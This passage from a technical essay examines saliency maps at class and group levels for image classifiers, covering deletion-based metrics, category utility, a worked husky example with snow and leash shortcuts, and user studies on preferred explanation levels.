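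Their correction worked on medical benchmarks, but it would be harder to fit on ImageNet, where 1,000 classes would give it just over a million parameters at each level of masking. For such cases, Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version that rescales each logit separately.

### Testing both maps on both questions

Elisha and colleagues also used each metric to score only maps designed for the question it tests. Grad-CAM's PGS comes from a map made for the group, and its CCS comes from a map that contrasts two classes. They didn't test the ordinary sports car map on the "car" question, which is the comparison that matters most to someone choosing a map, so we don't know whether the group map explains "car" any better.

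A crossed experiment would test each map on both questions.

1. For each photograph, make one map for the class and one for its group, using the same saliency method, the same network layer and the same kind of score, such as the log-odds.
2. Delete pixels in the order given by each map, and record both the class probability and the group probability at every step.
3. Do the same with several random rankings, which should have the same coarse or fine texture as the maps.
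4. Divide each drop by the starting probability and average it over the steps. Call the result D.
5. Compare D with the result for a random ranking, using E = (D − D_random) / (1 − D_random).

E is 0 for a map that does no better than chance and 1 for a map that removes all the probability at the first step. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) uses a similar relative drop for segmentation maps.

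The outcome might look like this, with invented values of D and the resulting E in brackets:

| Pixels deleted by | Drop in "husky" | Drop in "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Husky map | 80% (0.60) | 55% (0.18) |
| Dog map | 70% (0.40) | 65% (0.36) |
| Random ranking | 50% (0) | 45% (0) |

The group map is worth making if it scores higher than the husky map in the "dog" column. Here it does, with 0.36 against 0.18. To find out whether "dog" is easier to explain than "husky", we compare the dog map's score on "dog" with the husky map's score on "husky". In this example, "husky" is easier to explain (0.60 against 0.36), even though the dog map explains "dog" better than the husky map does.

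If the two maps scored about the same on "dog", an ordinary class map would be good enough, at least for that network and method. But similar scores would be uninformative for photographs in which husky has nearly all of the group's probability, because the two maps then have almost the same target. The experiment should therefore separate its results by the class's share of the group's probability. It could also use a check from *CASE*, which counts how many of the highest-ranked pixels two maps have in common. If the husky and dog maps mark nearly the same pixels, they can't differ much in any deletion test.

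### Why the scale can decide the answer

Dividing by the starting probability matters because, without it, either the group or the class can look easier to explain, depending on the measure. The probability of "dog" is never lower than that of "husky", whatever the mask. If pixels are deleted in the same order, the area under the curve is therefore at least as large for "dog", which makes the group look at least as hard to explain as the class. But "dog" also starts higher. If "husky" starts at 64% and "dog" at 88%, and masking takes both to zero, "dog" drops 24 points more. Measured by the total drop, the group may look easier.

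The relative measure has a clearer meaning. Since the class probability is the group probability times the class's share of the group,

p_c(α) / p_c(0) = [p_G(α) / p_G(0)] × [s(α) / s(0)]

where s is that share. The class therefore loses a larger fraction of its probability than the group does whenever masking lowers its share. Hiding the husky's face mask in the earlier example did this, cutting the husky's share of the group from 73% to 50%.

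The class in these tests is the one the network ranked first, so it usually starts with the largest share of its group. Damage to the photograph seems more likely to reduce that share than to increase it, so we would expect a larger relative drop for the class than for the group, which is the opposite of what Elisha and colleagues' scores suggest. But random masking would have a similar effect, so we can't tell from this which target would have the higher E.

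### Broad groups or distant alternatives?

Even on a common scale, the contrastive scores would be hard to compare. CCS compares a sports car with another car, while CGS compares cars with a different group, such as trucks. CGS therefore involves larger groups, but also alternatives that are less alike. Elisha and colleagues attribute the high CGS scores to the broader boundaries between groups, but that explanation would apply equally to a single class with a distant alternative, such as sports car against teapot.

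To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to vary the distance and the width independently:

| | Similar alternative | Distant alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Class** | Why husky and not malamute? | Why husky and not teapot? |
| **Group** | Why dog and not wolf or fox? | Why dog and not kitchenware? |

If a choice between "husky" and "teapot" were as easy to explain as one between "dog" and "kitchenware", the advantage would come from how different the alternatives are, not from using a group.

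Another useful control would replace "dog" with a random group of the same size, such as husky, teapot, violin, minivan and lakeside. In most photographs of a husky, the probability of this group would be almost the same as that of "husky", since the other members would add very little. If maps for the random group scored as well on that group as the dog maps did on "dog", the result for "dog" wouldn't show that shared features make a category easier to explain.

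## How wide the group should be: what a broader explanation shows and hides

A group-level map for an image of a husky can target "dog", "carnivore" or "animal", and widening the group changes which evidence the map highlights. Evidence is more general the more widely the group's members share it, and more specific the better it separates one member from the rest. Both depend on how wide the group is. For example, a muzzle is general within "dog", but within "animal" it is specific to dogs and a few similar animals.

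### Measuring generality and specificity

Psychologists who study categories have measures for both generality and specificity. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, discuss category validity, P(f|c), the probability that a member of category c has feature f, and cue validity, P(c|f), the probability that something with feature f belongs to c. Category validity measures generality, and cue validity measures specificity if we compute it within the group, for example as the probability that a dog with a face mask is a husky.

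To see how the measures change with the level, suppose a collection has photographs of 20 huskies, 80 other dogs, 100 other animals and 200 objects. All the dogs and 20 of the other animals, such as foxes, have a long muzzle. For this feature, the values are:

| Category | Category validity | Cue validity | Product | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 100% | 17% | 0.17 | 0.046 |
| Dog | 100% | 83% | 0.83 | 0.228 |
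| Animal | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.135 |
| Everything | 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

Neither validity can choose a level by itself. As Corter and Gluck explain, cue validity is always highest for the broadest category, and category validity generally favours the narrowest. An earlier proposal was to multiply the two, but they see no firm reason for choosing a product over some other combination. They derive category utility instead, which measures how much better a person can guess an object's features after learning its category:

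CU = P(c) Σ_k [P(f_k|c)² − P(f_k)²]

The squares come from assuming that people guess a feature as often as it occurs, so a feature with probability P is guessed correctly with probability P². The utility of "everything" is zero because learning that a photograph shows something doesn't help anyone guess what it looks like. "Dog" has the highest utility for the muzzle, but a broader category would have the highest utility for fur, and a narrower one for the face mask.

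These measures describe the photographs, but a network may not use a feature that every dog has. To measure what the network uses, we can hide the region that a map marks and record two results. We measure generality by the share of the group's members whose odds against the classes outside the group fall, and specificity by how much the class's share of the group's probability falls. In the example with four classes, hiding the body lowers the odds of both dogs and leaves the husky's share of "dog" at 73%. Hiding the face mask lowers only the husky's odds and cuts its share to 50%. With 100 breeds, the test should use photographs of many breeds, because the logits of breeds with very low probability, like the chihuahua in the earlier example, can change in ways that have little to do with the prediction.

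PGS, Elisha and colleagues' score for group maps, depends only on the total probability that the group loses, not on how the loss is spread over the members. They say it captures generality rather than specificity, but if husky has nearly all of the group's probability, a map of a husky's face mask could get a high PGS even though most dogs have no such markings.

### From "husky" to "animal"

The same classifier gives the photograph 64% for husky, 24% for malamute, 9% for cat and 3% for car. We widen the target from "husky" to "dog", then to "animal", which adds the cat, and finally to all four classes. The table shows the gradient of each target's log-probability and how the target's probability changes when we hide a feature.

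| Target | Probability | Gradient, body | Gradient, face mask | Body's share of the total | Probability without body | Probability without face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 64% | 0.238 | 0.356 | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| Dog | 88% | 0.238 | 0.087 | 73% | 50% | 80% |
| Animal | 97% | 0.058 | 0.021 | 73% | 87% | 95% |
| All classes | 100% | 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 100% |

Widening the group from "husky" to "dog" raises the body's share of the gradient from 40% to 73%. Widening it beyond "dog" mainly shrinks the gradient, as always happens when the group's probability nears 1. The gradient for all the classes together is exactly zero, because their probabilities sum to 1 whatever the photograph shows.

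A heatmap can hide this shrinking. After rescaling, the maps for "dog" and "animal" look identical, although the body's gradient is only a quarter as large for "animal" as for "dog". The log-odds have the same drawback. Their gradients for "animal" are 1.82 for the body and 0.67 for the face mask, close to the 2 and 0.73 for "dog", yet hiding the body lowers the probability of "animal" by only 10 percentage points. The log-odds are still the better target for drawing a map when the classifier is confident, but readers also need to see the group's probability and how far it falls when the marked region is hidden.

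The body's share stays at 73% for "animal" because neither feature affects the cat. Widening a group reveals new evidence only if the new members share some evidence with the old ones. Suppose fur contributes 1 to the logits of the husky, the malamute and the cat, and the logits are otherwise the same as before. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to fur is then 0.09 for "husky", 0.27 for "dog" and 1 for "animal". Fur adds little to the log-odds of "dog" because it also raises the logit of the cat, the main alternative.

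We don't have to settle on one level, because the split of the husky map into a group part and a within-group part can continue up the hierarchy:

log p_husky = log p_animal + log p(dog|animal) + log p(husky|dog)

The gradients of the three parts are (0.058, 0.021), (0.180, 0.066) and (0, 0.269), with the body's value first in each pair. They add up to the husky map and show separately why the classifier chose an animal, a dog among animals, and a husky among dogs.

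### Snow and leashes

Every level can hide a cue that matters at another level. Suppose a photograph shows a husky on a leash in the snow, and the classifier gives it the same four logits as before. The animal's body adds 2 to the logits of both dogs, and the leash adds 1.5 to both. The snow adds 1 to the husky logit and subtracts 1 from the malamute logit, perhaps because most of the malamutes in the training photographs were on grass. The gradients of the log-odds are:

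| Question | Body | Leash | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky and not malamute? | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Why husky? | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Why dog? | 2 | 1.5 | 0.46 |

Only the snow determines which breed the classifier favors. Without it, the logits for husky and malamute swap, so husky falls from 64% to 24% and malamute rises from 24% to 64%. The probability of "dog" stays at 88%, so a method that compares the photograph with and without the snow would give the snow no importance for "dog". The gradient gives it a little importance, because slightly more snow would raise the probability of husky by more than it would lower that of the less probable malamute. Someone who saw only the dog map could reasonably conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the animal, and would miss that it chooses the breed by the background.

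The leash has the opposite effect and does not appear in the contrast between husky and malamute. But removing the leash would lower the probability of "dog" from 88% to 62%, and the classifier might well classify a cat on a leash as a dog.

A cue therefore shows up most clearly at the level where it separates the classes. If greenery raised the logits of all the animals by the same amount, it would cancel out of the explanation for "why dog and not cat?" and appear only when we compared animals with objects.

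### Matching the level to the task

If a classifier labels a malamute as a husky, it has confused two classes within the group "dog". A map for the whole group explains the correct part of the answer, that the animal is a dog. The useful map is one that contrasts the two breeds.

If the classifier labels a husky as a Persian cat, the error is between groups. The obvious contrast, Persian cat against husky, includes evidence that has nothing to do with the error:

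log(p_persian / p_husky) = log(p_cat / p_dog) + log p(persian|cat) − log p(husky|dog)

Here p_cat and p_dog are group probabilities. Only the first term concerns the confusion of cats with dogs, while the others concern why the classifier preferred this breed of cat to other cats and this breed of dog to other dogs. A long coat might dominate the map because it distinguishes Persians from other cats, even if it didn't contribute to the mistake. Contrasting the two group logits avoids this problem.

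When the source of a problem is unclear, the classifier's probabilities can help locate it. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) describes a method that maps a model's outputs onto a human hierarchy of concepts and computes the model's confidence in the concepts at each level. In the husky example, the classifier gives 97% to "animal", 91% to "dog" among the animals and 73% to "husky" among the dogs, so most of the doubt concerns the breed. This method takes little computation and can help choose a level before making any maps. However, it can't reveal a shortcut that makes the classifier confident, such as the leash, which would raise the confidence in "dog" without any sign of a problem.

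An audit for shortcuts therefore needs maps at several levels. It should include at least maps contrasting the breeds the classifier confuses, a map of the group's log-odds, and a map for a wider category. It should also cover many photographs, since one picture of a husky in snow can't show whether the classifier depends on snow in general.

### The level people prefer

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argue that taxonomies of everyday objects have a basic level, the broadest level at which the members still have a lot in common. "Chair" is at this level, between "furniture" and "kitchen chair". Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common, while kitchen chairs share most of theirs with other chairs.

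In the first of their twelve experiments, 200 students listed the attributes of objects, with 75 seconds for each name. The 90 names came from three levels of nine taxonomies, and an attribute counted only if at least six students had listed it. Other experiments compared the objects' outlines and the movements people make when using them. Basic categories were the broadest categories whose members shared many attributes and had similar shapes. They were also the first categories people used when they saw an object, and the first that children named.

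Corter and Gluck point out that basic-level names also tend to be short and common, which could explain some of these results. But experiments with invented categories produced similar effects. People learned the middle level fastest when researchers arranged the features so that this level should be basic.

"Dog" is probably a basic category for most people, so "why dog?" is a natural question to ask about a photograph of a husky. Park and colleagues drew on Rosch and colleagues' research when they built ImageNet-3L, and they also put "dog" at the basic level. Dogs have similar shapes, which suggests that a map for "dog" can mark a recognisable form. Animals as a whole have no typical shape, and maps from classifiers trained on phyla did break up into scattered regions. However, Rosch's research examined how people categorise objects, and people may want more detail in an explanation than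 in a name.

The most relevant study of preferences concerns labels. In *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (first titled *Your "Labrador" is My "Dog"*), Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021) tested 200 people on their knowledge of birds and selected 50, in five groups from novices to experts. Each participant saw 100 photographs from CUB. The first question stated that the photograph showed a bird and asked whether its order, family or species label, or none of these, further defined it. The second asked whether they had felt an impulse to choose more than one label.

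Participants chose the species for 36.4% of the photographs, the family for 30.4%, the order for 29.2% and none for 4%. Those who knew more about birds tended to choose narrower labels. Most also wanted more than one label, whichever they had chosen first, and among the experts this was the answer in close to 80% of cases. (The introduction to the paper gives 36.4% as the share of choices that favoured a single label, but in the results it is the share for species.)

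The study supports offering several levels, but it provides less evidence about the choice between "flamingo" and "bird" than its title suggests. "Bird" was never an option because participants already knew from the question that they were looking at a bird. The broadest choice was an order such as Passeriformes, which most novices would find less familiar than "sparrow". Participants also faced no penalty for accepting more labels. Chang and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for their classifier's order, family and species outputs, but they do not report testing these maps with the participants.

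A 2025 survey of 58 people, *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, found a weaker effect of expertise. Participants preferred short, moderately detailed explanations of software, and how well they knew the app had little influence on their preference.

People can also prefer an explanation without learning from it. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) compares hierarchical and flat explanations of a robot's decisions when it interacts with a group of people. Rated separately, the two kinds scored 4.28 and 4.18, which was not a significant difference. When participants saw both kinds side by side for four video clips, they favoured the hierarchical explanation for 2.60 clips on average and the flat one for 1.50, with ties counting for both. Neither kind made participants better at predicting what the robot would do.

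Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) did find an effect on understanding in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. Their 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two examples with written explanations, then classified six new cases without help. Some explanations merged details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud" for two habitats that both showed a flower needs water. Others left out details that all the examples shared, and some did both.

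Merging details made participants more accurate than the full explanations did, whether or not shared details were also left out. Leaving out shared details without merging did not significantly improve accuracy, but participants who got both changes answered faster. Confidence did not differ significantly. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the group sizes were very uneven, ranging from 15 to 44 people.

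Merging water and mud is like replacing "husky or malamute" with "dog", and leaving out what the examples share is like a contrastive map. Saribatur and colleagues merged details only when the distinction didn't affect the answer. By the same rule, merging the breeds is harmless for someone who wants to know why an image was classified as a dog, but not for someone investigating a confusion between breeds. It is unknown whether the benefit carries over from written rules to heatmaps.

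For saliency maps, there are only suggestions, such as Elisha and colleagues' proposal that clinicians might prefer explanations at the level of an organ, while patients might benefit from explanations of a specific lesion. They report no user study, and their proposal gives experts the broader explanation, whereas Chang and colleagues found that experts preferred narrower labels. The example also mixes two kinds of hierarchy. A husky is a kind of dog, but a lesion is part of an organ, so moving from lesion to organ may enlarge the marked region without widening the category. Rosch and colleagues excluded such part-whole relations from their taxonomies.

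The CWOX user study came closest to testing maps at different levels, but its participants only matched maps to single classes. A direct test could show people maps of the same photographs for "husky", "dog" and "animal", then ask them to predict how the classifier's output would change if the snow, the leash or the animal's face were hidden.
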